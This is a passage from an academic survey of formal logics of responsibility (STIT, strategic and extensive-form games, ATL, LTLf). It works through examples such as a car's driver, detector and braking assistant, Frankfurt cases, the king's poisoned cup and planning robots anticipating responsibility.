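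Dropping the axiom creates another problem, which Sergot also describes. A man on a high roof may jump, which would certainly kill him. A sniper may shoot him, but only if he jumps. He jumps and the sniper shoots. The man dies in every history in which the sniper shoots, so the sniper sees to it that he dies. The model is exactly the same if the sniper is replaced by an onlooker who may scream, but only if the man jumps, so the onlooker's scream also guarantees the death. Sergot concludes that STIT logic does not represent causal dependence, and that his definitions express what he wants only when the agents' actions are causally independent.

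### Who guaranteed the collision?

In the car example, suppose the obstacle is in place and the driver, the detector and the assistant each choose between two options at the same moment. If their choices are independent, there are eight histories, two of which end in a collision, as in Kerkhove and colleagues' game.

The driver's choice to keep driving leaves four histories open, and in two of them the assistant brakes and prevents the collision. The assistant's choice also leaves four open, and in two of those the driver brakes, so neither choice alone guarantees the collision. The intersection of their choices contains only two histories, and both end in a collision. The driver and the assistant are therefore actively responsible together, like Alice and Bob.

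The detector's silence does not guarantee a collision, since only one of the four histories it leaves open ends in one. The detector also belongs to no minimal group, so by Sergot's definition it is a bystander, although in the causal model its silence was a but-for cause. The results differ because the causal model's equations make the assistant brake whenever there is a signal, whereas the independence axiom lets it brake or drive on whether or not there is a signal.

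If we restore the equation for the assistant and give up independence, only four histories remain, one for each combination of what the driver and the detector do. The assistant drives on in only one, which ends in a collision. The assistant now guarantees the collision by itself, and so do the driver and the detector together. This case partly resembles the onlooker's scream, since the assistant's driving on guarantees a collision only because it never drives on unless the driver does too. Whether the machine is solely responsible or shares responsibility with the driver thus depends on an axiom about which combinations of actions are possible.

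### Outcomes that depend on chance

An agent does not guarantee an outcome that depends partly on luck. Streit adapts another of Sergot's examples, in which Alice and Bob can each carry a vase outside, where rain would ruin it. Alice takes it out, Bob does nothing, and it rains. Alice did not guarantee the damage, because it might not have rained. She and Bob did not guarantee it together either, so nobody counts as actively responsible, even though it seems obvious that Alice is responsible and Bob is not.

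Sergot's solution is to require a guaranteed risk instead of a guaranteed outcome. Let Ag be the set of all agents, and let ⟨Ag⟩*p* mean that *p* was possible given what all of them did. A group *G* is then responsible for *p* if

*p* ∧ [*G*]⟨Ag⟩*p* ∧ ¬□⟨Ag⟩*p*

In words, *p* happened, the group's choice ensured that *p* was possible, and that possibility was avoidable. Alice meets this condition because once she had taken the vase outside, rain could ruin it whatever Bob did. Bob does not meet it, because his inaction would have been harmless if Alice had also done nothing.

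The revised test also works for a case that Streit uses against other definitions. Alice and Bob each load a gun with either a blank or a bullet and fire at an innocent person. Blanks are harmless, one bullet may kill, and two certainly will. Both choose bullets, and the victim dies. Only the pair guaranteed the death, but Streit thinks that each of them is individually responsible, at least in part. Each is also responsible under Sergot's formula, because each guaranteed a risk of death that would not have existed if both had chosen blanks.

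Sergot's formula fails, however, when some risk is unavoidable. At the snowy junction that Mu and Najib describe, neither vehicle tried to brake, but either might have failed to stop even if it had braked. A collision was therefore possible whatever the vehicles did, so neither is responsible for it under the formula.

Streit argues that such cases call for probabilities. On this view, an agent is responsible for an outcome that occurred if another available action would have made it less likely. Active responsibility is the special case in which the agent's actual choice gave the outcome a probability of 1. Sergot disagrees with Naumov and Tao about whether to hold the other agents' actions fixed when judging passive responsibility, and Streit also uses probabilities to explain this disagreement.

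This handles the junction case, since braking would have made a collision less likely. But it also makes people responsible for harms they made only slightly more likely. Anyone who drives to work adds a little to the risk of a crash, even if they drive perfectly. Responsibility seems to require more than just any increase in risk, though a guarantee is too much to require.

### Adding causes to choices

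An agent can also fail to guarantee an outcome just because someone else could have prevented it. In Canavotto's example, Alice shoots and kills Dan while Beth, who could have knocked Alice's arm aside, is frozen with fear. Alice's choice leaves open some histories in which Beth intervenes and Dan lives. Alice therefore did not see to it that Dan died, even though a jury would still hold her responsible for his death.

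Alexandru Baltag, Canavotto and Sonja Smets refined the logic for such cases, and Canavotto presents the refinement in her dissertation. They add types of action. In standard STIT logic an action is only a set of histories, so one can state that Ann guaranteed that a glass would break, but not that she did it by dropping the glass. They also add a relation of opposing between actions. For example, Beth's hitting Alice's arm opposes Alice's shooting because it would interfere with the shooting. An outcome is an expected result of an action if it follows in every history in which the agent performs the action unopposed.

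Baltag, Canavotto and Smets then define three grades of responsibility:

- An agent is potentially responsible if the outcome occurred, was not settled, and was an expected result of the agent's action.
- It is strongly responsible if, in addition, it had another action available and its actual one was a but-for cause of the outcome, given what the others did.
- It is plainly responsible if it meets the same conditions with a NESS cause in place of the but-for cause.

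Alice is responsible for Dan's death in all three senses, and Beth is responsible in none of them. Beth's standing still was a but-for cause, although death is not an expected result of standing still. Suppose Carl also fires at Dan, but Diana runs in front of the bullet. Carl is then only potentially responsible for the death. Canavotto compares this to attempted murder.

The modeller has to decide which actions oppose which, and this choice can determine who counts as responsible. In the car example, one would naturally count the assistant's braking as opposing the driver's driving on, and the driver's braking as opposing the assistant's. A collision is then an expected result of each one's driving on, and both are strongly responsible as individuals. Canavotto also considers two people who push a man off a cliff when neither push would have been enough alone. Standing by does not oppose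 anyone's push, so only the pair is responsible. Yet the two cases have the same structure in standard STIT logic, since in both the outcome occurs only if two agents each do their part.

Canavotto sees this dependence on the modeller as an advantage, because it separates building a causal story from justifying it. But it also means that much of the judgement about who is responsible goes into the model before anyone applies the definitions, as it does with Halpern's theory of what is normal. Streit objects that the refinement still assigns too little responsibility when chance is involved. For example, the vase's ruin is not an expected result of Alice taking it outside, because the vase may stay dry even if nobody opposes her.

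### From a single choice to a strategy

Baltag, Canavotto and Smets consider only agents who act at the same moment, but many outcomes result from a series of choices. In *Responsibility in Extensive Form Games*, Shi (2023) examines two ways of extending guarantees to a series of choices and finds problems with both. The main example is Montana's procedure for executive clemency, which Barry Beach used after his murder conviction. A board can deny a petition or recommend it to the governor, who can then grant or refuse clemency.

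In *strategic* seeing-to-it, an agent sees to an outcome if its whole strategy guarantees that outcome. A governor who plans to refuse every recommendation has a strategy that guarantees Beach will stay in prison. But if the board denies the petition, the governor never has to act, and nobody else can tell what the governor would have done. An observer could read the strategy of a pre-programmed machine, but Shi thinks holding an agent responsible for an unused plan amounts to accusing it of "thoughtcrime".

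In *achievement* seeing-to-it, an agent sees to an outcome if the agent's choice removes the last possibility of avoiding it. If the board recommends clemency and the governor grants it, the governor sees to it that Beach goes free, even though the governor could never have freed him without the board. Shi also describes a doctor who leaves a critically ill patient unattended for six days and then gives a treatment that is certain to work. The doctor achieves the cure in this sense, but hardly deserves praise for guaranteeing it, since the patient could have died on any of those days. Shi therefore combines the two ideas, requiring an agent both to have the power to guarantee the outcome throughout and to remove the last alternative.

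In Kerkhove and colleagues' game, the assistant moves after the driver and the detector. The driver has already failed to brake, so the assistant removes the last chance of avoiding the collision and is solely responsible under achievement seeing-to-it. If the driver had moved last, the driver would have been solely responsible. Nobody is responsible under Shi's combined definition, because at the start neither the driver nor the assistant could have guaranteed a collision without the other.

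## Being able to prevent the outcome: strategic games

At the start, neither the driver nor the assistant could have guaranteed the collision alone, but either could have prevented it. People often excuse themselves by denying that they had this power. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020) connects excuses such as "I had no choice" to the principle in its title, which holds that people are morally responsible only for actions they could have avoided. Frankfurt's *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) stated the principle in order to attack it.

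### From a principle to a definition

Naumov and Tao (2018), in *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games*, turn the principle into a definition. Their example is a 2018 shooting in California in which a four-year-old boy accidentally killed his two-year-old cousin. Police arrested the girl's grandfather on two charges. The first was having a gun as a convicted felon, and by having it he guaranteed that he broke the law. The second was child endangerment. He did nothing that guaranteed the girl's death, but he could have prevented it by locking the gun away.

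In a strategic game, every agent chooses one action without seeing what the others choose. A play consists of everyone's choices and the outcome, and the same choices may lead to different outcomes. A coalition *C* is responsible for *p* in a play if

- *p* is true in that play;
- the members of *C* had actions available that would have made *p* false, whatever the other agents did.

In STIT notation, this is *p* ∧ ◇[*C*]¬*p*, where ◇ means "it was possible that". The grandfather could have ensured that the girl lived by hiding the gun. He left it exposed, which meant she could have died or lived, and she died, so he is responsible. This is passive responsibility, which Naumov and Tao first called blameworthiness and later counterfactual responsibility.

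The definition goes further than the principle, which is about a person's own conduct and gives only a necessary condition for responsibility. Under the definition, the power to prevent an outcome is sufficient for responsibility for it. A modeller who lists the Queen of England as a player therefore makes her responsible for every plant that she alone could have saved.

An agent can guarantee an outcome it could not have prevented, and it can also have been able to prevent an outcome it did not guarantee. Naumov and Tao (2023) show this in *Counterfactual and Seeing-to-it Responsibilities in Strategic Games* with an example from Halpern. Company A dumps 100 kilograms of pollutant into a river, company B dumps 60, and the fish die. Whether each company guaranteed the deaths or could have prevented them depends on how much pollutant it takes to kill the fish.

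| Lethal amount | Who guaranteed the deaths | Who could have prevented them |
|---|---|---|
| 120 kg | Neither company alone | Each company |
| 80 kg | Company A | Company A |
| 50 kg | Each company | Neither company alone |

### Whatever the others do, or given what they did

To say that someone could have prevented an outcome, we have to decide what to assume about everyone else. Naumov and Tao require an action that would have worked whatever the others did. Sergot requires only one that would have worked given what the others actually did:

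*p* ∧ ⟨Ag∖*G*⟩[Ag]¬*p*

Here Ag∖*G* is everyone outside the group *G*. The formula means that *p* happened, but *G* could have ruled it out by acting differently while everyone else acted as they did. The two readings give the same result in the river example. If agents are independent, an action that rules out *p* whatever the others do also rules it out given what they actually did, so anyone responsible on Naumov and Tao's reading is also responsible on Sergot's.

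The readings give different results for the case in which Alice carried the vase outside and rain ruined it. Streit models this case with eight possible worlds, which reduce to four combinations of choices.

| | Bob takes the vase out | Bob leaves it inside |
|---|---|---|
| Alice takes the vase out | Ruined if it rains | Ruined if it rains (actual choices) |
| Alice leaves it inside | Ruined if it rains | Safe |

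On Naumov and Tao's reading, Alice is responsible only if one of her actions would have kept the vase safe in both columns. None would, because Bob might have taken the vase out himself, so she is not responsible. On Sergot's reading, only the column that Bob actually chose matters. Alice is responsible, because in that column she could have kept the vase safe by leaving it inside. Bob is not responsible, because given that Alice took the vase out, nothing he could do would have kept it safe.

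Naumov and Tao can still hold Alice and Bob responsible as a pair, since together they could have kept the vase inside. But under one of their axioms, Fairness, a coalition responsible for an outcome in one play is responsible for it in every play where the outcome occurs. The pair would therefore still be responsible if Bob had carried the vase out instead. This is a serious weakness in a test meant to identify who ruined the vase.

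Sergot also rejects two simpler tests. Under the first, a person is responsible if the vase *would* have survived had they acted differently. Alice doesn't meet this condition, because Bob could have taken the vase out instead. Under the second, it is enough that the vase *might* have survived. This makes Bob responsible too, because he could have carried the vase out and it might not have rained.

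Sergot's reading has trouble when one agent's action depends on another's. In the earlier example, the sniper can shoot the man on the roof only if the man jumps. If he jumps and the sniper shoots, Naumov and Tao's test makes the man responsible for his own death, because he could have saved himself by staying on the roof. Sergot's reading requires holding the sniper's shot fixed, which leaves no alternative in which the man stays on the roof, so he is not responsible. Sergot suggests holding fixed only those actions that do not causally depend on the agent's own, but acknowledges that this does not fit the semantics of STIT logic.

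Both readings fail in Streit's case of the blanks, in which Alice and Bob both fired bullets although one bullet alone might not have killed the victim. If Alice had loaded a blank, Bob's bullet might still have killed the victim, so she could not have ensured that the victim survived, even given what Bob did. The same is true of Bob, though the two of them together could have ensured it.

Whether this result is wrong depends on what belonging to a responsible pair implies. Sergot proves that the members of the smallest groups that could have prevented an outcome, given what the others did, are also the members of the smallest groups that guaranteed an avoidable risk of it. Alice and Bob each guaranteed such a risk, so the analysis identifies both of them. But Streit wants each to be responsible as an individual, and neither reading of "could have prevented" gives that result.

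### Making the outcome less likely

Streit thinks that all these judgements are based on his probabilistic idea that agents are responsible for outcomes they could have made less likely. To express it, he gives every possible world a positive weight. The probability of an outcome under an action is the total weight of the worlds in which both occur, divided by the total weight of the worlds in which the agent performs the action. The group is responsible if the outcome occurred and its probability under the group's actual action, *k*, is greater than its probability under some alternative, *c*.

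This idea also has two versions, depending on whether we hold the other agents' actions fixed when calculating the probabilities. Each version has two special cases that need no probabilities.

| | Others' actions left open | Others' actions held fixed |
|---|---|---|
| The alternative would have ruled out the outcome (*c* = 0) | Passive responsibility, as Naumov and Tao define it | Passive responsibility, as Sergot defines it |
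| The actual choice made the outcome certain (*k* = 1) | Active responsibility | A second kind of active responsibility |

Streit believes the definition in the bottom right is new. It handles the blanks correctly because, given Bob's bullet, Alice's bullet made the death certain, while a blank would have left the victim a chance of survival.

Alice is responsible for the ruined vase under both probabilistic versions. Suppose there is an even chance of rain and an even chance that Bob takes the vase out. If Alice takes it out, the probability of ruin is 1/2. If she leaves it inside, the probability is 1/4, or 0 if we hold Bob's actual choice fixed. Streit allows any positive weights, which is too permissive. The weights could make it very likely that Bob will carry the vase into the rain whenever Alice leaves it inside. Leaving it inside would then make ruin more likely than taking it out,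 so Alice would no longer be responsible if we leave Bob's choice open.

Streit concludes that neither reading is better in general, because they suit different background assumptions. It makes sense to hold Bob's action fixed if Alice knows what he will do, and to leave it open if she does not. Streit therefore thinks that trading counterexamples cannot settle Sergot's disagreement with Naumov and Tao.

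This explains well why both definitions seemed plausible. It is less helpful for assigning responsibility after an accident, because leaving the others' actions open requires a probability for each of their possible actions, and Streit does not explain where these probabilities should come from. Sergot's test requires only a record of what the others did and a model of what could have followed.

### Acts and policies

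The two readings give the same result in the car example. The driver and the assistant could each have prevented the collision by braking, whatever anyone else did, so each is passively responsible.

The detector is not responsible on either reading. If we leave the others' actions open, they might have ignored a signal. If we hold their actions fixed, the assistant drives on even after a signal, because it actually drove on.

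In the causal model, however, the detector's silence was a but-for cause of the collision, because under its equation the assistant would have braked if the detector had signalled. The causal test therefore holds the assistant's *policy* fixed, while Sergot's test holds the assistant's *act* fixed.

| Could this agent have prevented the collision? | Whatever the others did | Given the others' acts | Given the others' policies |
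|---|---|---|---|
| Driver | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Assistant | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Detector | No | No | Yes |

Holding the policy fixed seems more sensible for a machine with a known program. An investigator checking whether a signal would have helped will look at how the assistant responds to signals, and would learn little by imagining that it ignored one. With people, we may not know what they would have done in circumstances that never arose.

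### Games with an order of moves

Baier and colleagues represent policies directly. They use extensive-form games, which are trees in which a player or chance moves at each branching point. Points that a player cannot tell apart form an information set, and the player must follow the same rule at all of them. When players form a coalition, they pool their information. Baier and colleagues define three kinds of responsibility, and in each case count only the smallest coalitions that meet the condition:

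- A coalition has *forward* responsibility if it has a strategy that avoids the outcome in every play.
- It has *strategic backward* responsibility for what happened in a particular play if, at some point in that play, it still had a strategy that would have avoided the outcome whatever the others did. The strategy must also work from every other point in the same information set.
- It has *causal backward* responsibility if a different strategy would have avoided the outcome, given the strategies the others were following and the chance events that occurred.

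Baier and colleagues prove that causal backward responsibility matches but-for causation in games translated from causal models. The detector is therefore causally responsible for the collision if the modeller counts it as a player. It is not strategically responsible, because it could not have made the assistant brake.

The difference between the two backward notions is clearest when players act without knowing something important. Suppose two people each secretly choose heads or tails, and their choices differ. Either could have prevented the mismatch by choosing the other side, so each is causally responsible for it. But neither is strategically responsible alone, because neither knew what the other had chosen.

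Chance can have the same effect. Ten marksmen fire at a prisoner, knowing that exactly one of their rifles is loaded but not which. The marksman with the loaded rifle is causally responsible for the death, but only the squad as a whole is strategically responsible, because no marksman knew that holding his own fire would save the prisoner.

The assistant's ignorance does not excuse it in this way. Braking would have avoided a collision whether the detector was broken or the road was clear, so the assistant is strategically responsible. This result is harsh, because by the same reasoning the car should brake whenever the detector is silent. Baier and colleagues' games represent whether the bad outcome occurred, but not the drawbacks of avoiding it.

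Their example of bystanders shows that an agent's responsibility can depend on other people's policies. Three victims of a car accident need help, and four bystanders arrive one after another. Each can help one victim. The first does and the rest do not, so at least one victim dies. If the last three would have refused to help whatever happened, none of them is causally responsible alone, because two more helpers were needed. But if the fourth would have helped had the third done so, then the third could have ensured that all three victims were helped. In that case the third is causally responsible alone, although everyone acts just as before.

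This is plausible if the third bystander could have foreseen the fourth's reaction, but causal backward responsibility does not require that, so a person could become responsible because of a stranger's unspoken plans. Shi's worry about judging an agent by a strategy it never had to use also applies here to the strategies of the people around the agent.

### Avoiding the outcome or avoiding a part in it

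When two snipers shoot a victim at the same moment and either bullet alone would have killed him, neither sniper could have prevented the death, so neither is passively responsible on either reading. Braham and van Hees think both are morally responsible, because each could have avoided being a cause of the death.

The definition requires agency, or autonomous choice, but sets a low standard for it. A player needs only consistent preferences and the ability to choose means to ends, so even someone who gives in to a terrible threat chooses autonomously. Such a person is excused because they had no reasonable alternative.

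Braham and van Hees make the opportunity to do otherwise precise by defining the *avoidance potential* of a strategy. This is the number of feasible combinations of the other players' strategies in which an agent using the strategy would not be a causal factor for the outcome under the NESS test. A combination is feasible if it belongs to some equilibrium, meaning a way that rational players might play the game. An agent is responsible if it contributed causally to the outcome and had a reasonable alternative with a higher avoidance potential. In their 2012 article on this account, Braham and van Hees connect the idea to a reasonable demand that the agent should have acted otherwise.

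Suppose the second sniper is certain to shoot because he wants to kill the victim himself, which leaves only one feasible combination to consider. If the first sniper shoots, he is a causal factor, so shooting has an avoidance potential of 0. If he holds his fire, he is not a causal factor, so holding fire has an avoidance potential of 1. The first sniper shot, so he is responsible, even though the victim would have died anyway.

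But the same calculation gives an awkward result in another of Braham and van Hees's examples. Joan would like to go to a wedding with two friends. One prefers a concert, and the other will go to the wedding only if all three go. Joan goes to the cinema with the second friend and misses a wonderful wedding party. Braham and van Hees think she is responsible for missing the wedding, but not for the three of them not going together, because going together was never feasible.

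Joan's choice nevertheless has the same structure as the first sniper's. Going to the cinema was enough to prevent the three friends from attending together, so it was a causal factor. If she had gone to the wedding alone, the first friend's absence would still have prevented this, but her choice would not have contributed. Going to the wedding therefore had the higher avoidance potential. If the sniper is responsible for the death, then Joan is responsible for the friends' not going together, unless some further condition separates the cases.

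### Frankfurt's objection

Definitions of passive responsibility depend on the idea that people are responsible only if they could have acted otherwise, which Frankfurt rejects. In his first example, Jones has already decided to do something when someone threatens him with a terrible penalty unless he does it. Jones would have given in to the threat, but he acts on his earlier decision. Frankfurt thinks the threat does not reduce Jones's responsibility. One could object that Jones was still free to defy the threat and accept the penalty, so Frankfurt changes the example.

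In the new version, a man called Black wants Jones to perform a certain action. Suppose it is shooting Smith. Black can tell what Jones is about to decide. If Jones is about to decide against shooting, Black will make him decide to shoot and do it, perhaps by hypnosis or by manipulating his brain. But Jones decides to shoot Smith for his own reasons, and Black does nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

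1. Jones could not have done otherwise, because Black would have made him shoot Smith.
2. Black's presence played no part in leading Jones to act. Everything happened as it would have if Black had not been there.
3. A fact that plays no part in explaining why someone acted does not excuse the action.
4. Jones would have been responsible if Black had not been there.
5. Jones is therefore responsible, although he could not have done otherwise.

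If the argument succeeds, the principle of alternative possibilities is false. The argument depends mainly on premise 3, which Frankfurt defends by looking at how excuses work. When people tell us that they could not have avoided doing something, we usually take this to explain why they did it. We would not accept the excuse from someone who knew that being unable to avoid the act had nothing to do with his reasons for doing it.

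Whether Jones is responsible depends on the formal definition. Suppose Jones first chooses whether to shoot, and Black then chooses whether to intervene. Jones had no action that would have saved Smith whatever Black did, so he is not responsible on Naumov and Tao's reading. He is also not responsible if we hold Black's policy fixed, because that policy was to intervene if Jones held back. On Sergot's reading, we hold fixed what Black actually did, which was nothing. Smith would then have lived if Jones had held back, so Jones is responsible.

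This reply to Frankfurt works only if Black could have stayed out after Jones held back. Frankfurt points out that a machine programmed to do what Black does could take his place. If the modeller includes only histories that the program allows, no history has Jones holding back and the machine doing nothing, so Jones is no longer responsible under Sergot's test. Yet it is hard to see why Jones should be any less responsible when Black is replaced with a machine that also does nothing when Jones acts on his own.

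Another reply is to describe the outcome more precisely. In Naumov and Tao's logic, agents can be responsible for any fact about a play, including facts about how people acted. Jones could not have prevented Smith's death, but he could have prevented the more specific outcome that he shot Smith dead without Black's intervention. He is therefore passively responsible for that outcome.

Philosophers call the small alternative that remains to Jones a flicker of freedom. According to *Responsibility and the Ability to Do Otherwise*, Frankfurt replies that this alternative is too slight to matter morally, because the sign that would trigger Black's intervention comes before any real decision. His reply is persuasive here too, because if Jones had given the sign, he would still have shot Smith, but under Black's control. People who blame Jones for not doing otherwise hardly have that alternative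 in mind.

Braham and van Hees reply by dropping the requirement that Jones could have prevented the death. They require only that he could have avoided being a causal factor in it, as the first sniper could have by holding his fire. This is the best of the three replies because it explains why an unused backup does not excuse someone. But the second sniper would have fired his own gun, whereas Black would have made Jones fire. The account therefore applies to Jones only if a shot fired under Black's control would not have been Jones's own choice. The condition of autonomous choice can support that claim, but their standard for agency may be too low to establish it when Black works by changing what Jones wants.

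Frankfurt would replace the principle with a weaker one, that a person is not responsible for an action if he did it *only because* he could not have done otherwise. None of the definitions of passive responsibility can express this, because they compare what the players could have done and leave out why they acted as they did.

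## Responsibility over time: alternating-time and linear temporal logic

The power to prevent an outcome can pass from one agent to another as events unfold. In the car case, only the assistant could still prevent the collision once the driver had kept driving. Temporal logics can express who has this power at each moment. Models of responsibility use ATL to describe what coalitions can enforce and LTLf to describe finite runs of events.

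### What a coalition can enforce

A concurrent game structure is a map of the states a system can be in and the moves that lead from one to the next. It consists of

- a set of agents and a set of states;
- the actions open to each agent in each state;
- a transition function, which gives the next state for every combination of the agents' actions;
- a record of which facts are true in each state.

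ATL formulas say what a coalition Γ can achieve in such a structure:

- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩X*p*: Γ can ensure that *p* is true in the next state.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G*p*: Γ can ensure that *p* is always true from now on.
- ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩(*p* U *r*): Γ can ensure that *r* becomes true at some point and that *p* is true until then.

The formula ⟨⟨Γ⟩⟩G*p* is true in state *q* if the members of Γ have strategies that keep *p* true from *q* onward, whatever the other agents do. In the car game, with the obstacle in place, ⟨⟨driver⟩⟩G¬Col and ⟨⟨assistant⟩⟩G¬Col are both true at the start, but ⟨⟨detector⟩⟩G¬Col is false because the others could ignore a signal.

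Bulling and Dastani (2013), in *Coalitional Responsibility in Strategic Settings*, base responsibility on this kind of preventive power. Yazdanpanah, Dastani and colleagues (2019), in *Strategic Responsibility Under Imperfect Information*, point out that this account considers only one-step strategies and assumes that agents always know which state they are in. Under a one-step test applied just before the collision, only the assistant counts as responsible, because the driver's chance to brake has passed.

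### Before and after the outcome

Yazdanpanah and colleagues allow strategies of many steps. They also specify which states each agent cannot tell apart, and require uniform strategies, in which an agent acts the same way in all such states. In state *q*, a coalition Γ is *forward responsible* for avoiding a set of bad states if

- Γ has a uniform strategy that keeps every run from *q* out of the bad states;
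- no smaller coalition within Γ has such a strategy.

Once a bad state has occurred, a coalition is *backward responsible* if it had such a strategy in some earlier state on the actual history and is again minimal.

A coalition is backward responsible if and only if it was forward responsible in one of the states on the history. This theorem holds only if we judge minimality separately in each state, as in the ATL version of the definition. The original wording compares coalitions across the whole history, which can give a different result.

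Montana's clemency procedure shows the difference. At first, the board and the governor could free Beach together, but neither could do it alone. Suppose the board recommends clemency, which lets the governor free him alone, and the governor refuses. If we judge responsibility state by state, the governor is responsible alone, and the board and governor are also responsible as a pair. If we judge it across the whole history, the pair is no longer minimal, because the governor later had the power alone. The second reading is fairer to the board, which did everything it could for Beach, but the theorem fails under that reading.

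### The king's cup

Yazdanpanah and colleagues illustrate their definitions with a poisoning. Four community leaders, N, E, W and S, meet a king. N and E have pills containing 1 and 3 grams of poison, and W and S have pills containing 3 and 5 grams of an antidote. Each gram of antidote neutralises a gram of poison, but 4 leftover grams of either substance will kill. N and E have access to the king's wine first, then W and S, and nobody sees what anyone else does. All four drop their pills in the cup, and the 4 leftover grams of antidote kill the king.

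The table gives the result of every combination of choices. The rows show who adds poison, and the columns show who adds antidote.

| | Neither W nor S | W only | S only | W and S |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither N nor E | Plain wine: lives | 3 g antidote: lives | 5 g antidote: dies | 8 g antidote: dies |
| N only | 1 g poison: lives | 2 g antidote: lives | 4 g antidote: dies | 7 g antidote: dies |
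| E only | 3 g poison: lives | Nothing left over: lives | 2 g antidote: lives | 5 g antidote: dies |
| N and E | 4 g poison: dies | 1 g poison: lives | 1 g antidote: lives | 4 g antidote: dies (actual) |

A coalition can save the king if its members can choose so that he lives in every cell they leave open. No leader can do this alone. Four minimal groups can:

- **WS** can choose any column. If W drops the pill and S does not, the king lives whatever N and E did.
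- **NS** can both hold back. This leaves the first and third rows and the first two columns, and he lives in all four cells.
- **ES** can also both hold back, leaving the first two rows and the first two columns, which are safe too.
- **NEW** can have E drop the poison while N and W hold back. The cup then contains 3 grams of poison if S does nothing and 2 grams of antidote if S acts.

No pair within NEW can guarantee the king's survival. N and E can choose any row, but every row contains a cell in which he dies. If only N and W cooperate, E can hold back and S can drop the antidote, which kills the king whatever N and W do. If only E and W cooperate, each of their four combinations allows at least one outcome in which he dies.

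At the start, the responsible groups are NS, ES, WS and NEW. S belongs to three of these four groups, so it receives the largest share of responsibility under the Shapley value. Once N and E have both added poison, only W and S can still affect the outcome, and WS is the only group that can save the king.

Sergot's test, which holds the others' actions fixed, gives a very different result. Given what the others did, either W or S could have saved the king by holding back. N and E could not have saved him even together, because 8 grams of antidote would have gone into unpoisoned wine. Under this test, the two leaders who brought antidote are responsible and the two poisoners are not. The excess antidote did kill the king, but it seems wrong to clear two people who put poison in his cup, so the backward definition does better here.

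However, the case doesn't really test the requirement of uniform strategies. The paper attributes NW's failure to ignorance of what E and S do, but N and W could not save the king if E held back and S acted, even if W could see into the cup. The same four groups would be responsible if W and S could see everything that N and E had done.

A small change to the story shows a problem with the requirement. Suppose N holds back and the other three drop their pills, so that the king dies from 5 grams of antidote. After E's move, W alone could have saved the king by holding back, since the king lives in both of the cells that remain. "Never drop the pill" is a uniform strategy, so W is backward responsible alone. But W could not see the cup, so it could not have known that holding back would work. If E had held back too, S could still have killed the king. The definition requires W to act the same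 way in all states it cannot tell apart, but checks the result only from the actual state. Baier and colleagues avoid this by requiring the strategy to work from all of those states.

### Runs instead of states

Yazdanpanah and colleagues define a bad outcome as a set of states, whereas LTLf can directly describe outcomes that depend on a whole run, such as a robot watering a plant twice instead of once. X, G and U have the same meanings as in ATL, and F*p* means that *p* is true now or later. Because runs are finite, X*p* is false at the last step, which has no next state. The formulas do not express what agents can enforce, so the definitions of responsibility cover this separately by comparing agents' plans or strategies.

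*Anticipating Responsibility in Multiagent Planning* (Parker, Grandi and Lorini, 2023) defines responsibility for agents that follow plans, which are fixed sequences of actions. Active responsibility works as in STIT logic, with a plan in place of a single choice. Passive responsibility matches Sergot's reading, with the starting state and the other agents' plans held fixed.

Before acting, an agent *anticipates* responsibility for an outcome if its plan would leave it responsible for that outcome under some starting state it considers possible and some plans the other agents might follow.

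In their example, an autonomous vehicle approaches a junction without knowing whether a second vehicle has already crossed. At every step, each vehicle can go or wait, and they collide if both go when neither has crossed. With two steps to plan for, the first vehicle anticipates passive responsibility as follows.

| Plan | For a collision? | For failing to cross? |
|---|---|---|
| Go at once | Yes | Yes |
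| Wait, then go | Yes | Yes |
| Wait both times | No | Yes |

If the vehicle goes immediately, the other might go too, and waiting one step would have avoided the collision. If it waits and then goes, the other might have done the same, and going first would have been safe. The vehicle can eliminate the risk of being responsible for a collision only by never going, but then it is actively responsible for failing to cross.

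### How a planner uses anticipation

Parker and colleagues outline a way for a planner to run this check automatically using PDDL, a standard language for describing planning problems. The planner runs two copies of the situation side by side. In the first, the agent follows the plan under consideration. In the second, it can do anything, but every other agent must act as in the first. The planner searches for a case in which the bad outcome occurs in the first copy but not in the second. If there is one, the agent anticipates passive responsibility and can look for a different plan.

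Agents can also use anticipation to cooperate without communicating. Parker and colleagues prove that if each agent chooses a plan for which it anticipates no passive responsibility for missing a shared goal, the agents will achieve the goal, provided that it is achievable. Suppose two robots each stand next to a table, and the goal is for both tables to be lifted. Neither robot can guarantee this. But a robot that lifts its own table will not be passively responsible for a failure, because it could not have prevented the failure by acting differently. If both robots reason this way, they lift both tables.

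The theorem does not help the two vehicles at the junction if their shared goal is for both to cross within two steps. This is possible if one goes first and the other follows. But whatever plan a vehicle chooses, the other might choose one that clashes with it, in which case a different choice would have worked. Each vehicle therefore anticipates responsibility under every plan, which gives it no guidance on how to coordinate with the other.

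### When an agent has no excuse

Strategies, unlike plans, let an agent respond to what happens. *Responsibility Anticipation and Attribution in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2025) considers one agent with a strategy and an environment that responds with another. A specification defines what the environment may do, for example that it may rain at any time.

The definition of active responsibility is much as before. Passive responsibility comes in two versions:

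- An agent anticipates *weak* passive responsibility if, against some possible environment strategy, its own strategy leads to the outcome and another would have avoided it.
- It anticipates *strong* passive responsibility if, in addition, the other strategy avoids the outcome in every case in which the agent's own strategy does.

An agent with strong responsibility has no excuse, because an alternative was at least as good whatever the environment did, and sometimes better. An earlier version of the work, *Computational Grounding of Responsibility Attribution and Anticipation in LTLf* (De Giacomo, Lorini and colleagues, 2024), called this "inexcusable" responsibility.

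Both versions correspond to existing ideas in the automatic construction of strategies. A *dominant* strategy avoids the outcome in every case where some strategy could. A *best-effort* strategy is one that no other strategy improves on by avoiding the outcome in all the same cases and at least one more. The paper proves that an agent anticipates weak responsibility exactly when its strategy is not dominant, and strong responsibility exactly when its strategy is not best-effort.

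Suppose a robot's plant needs watering exactly once, by the robot or by rain, and the robot does not know whether it will rain.

| Robot's strategy | No rain | One evening shower | Weak responsibility anticipated? | Strong responsibility anticipated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Never water | Fails | Succeeds | Yes | No |
| Water in the morning | Succeeds | Fails | Yes | No |
| Water morning and evening | Fails | Fails | Yes | Yes |

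Every strategy in the table carries weak responsibility, so trying to avoid it gives a robot no reason to prefer one strategy to another. Avoiding strong responsibility rules out only the hopeless strategy of watering twice. De Giacomo and colleagues therefore consider the strong version more useful for choosing strategies. Best-effort strategies always exist, even though dominant ones rarely do. When a dominant strategy exists, the best-effort strategies are exactly the dominant ones.

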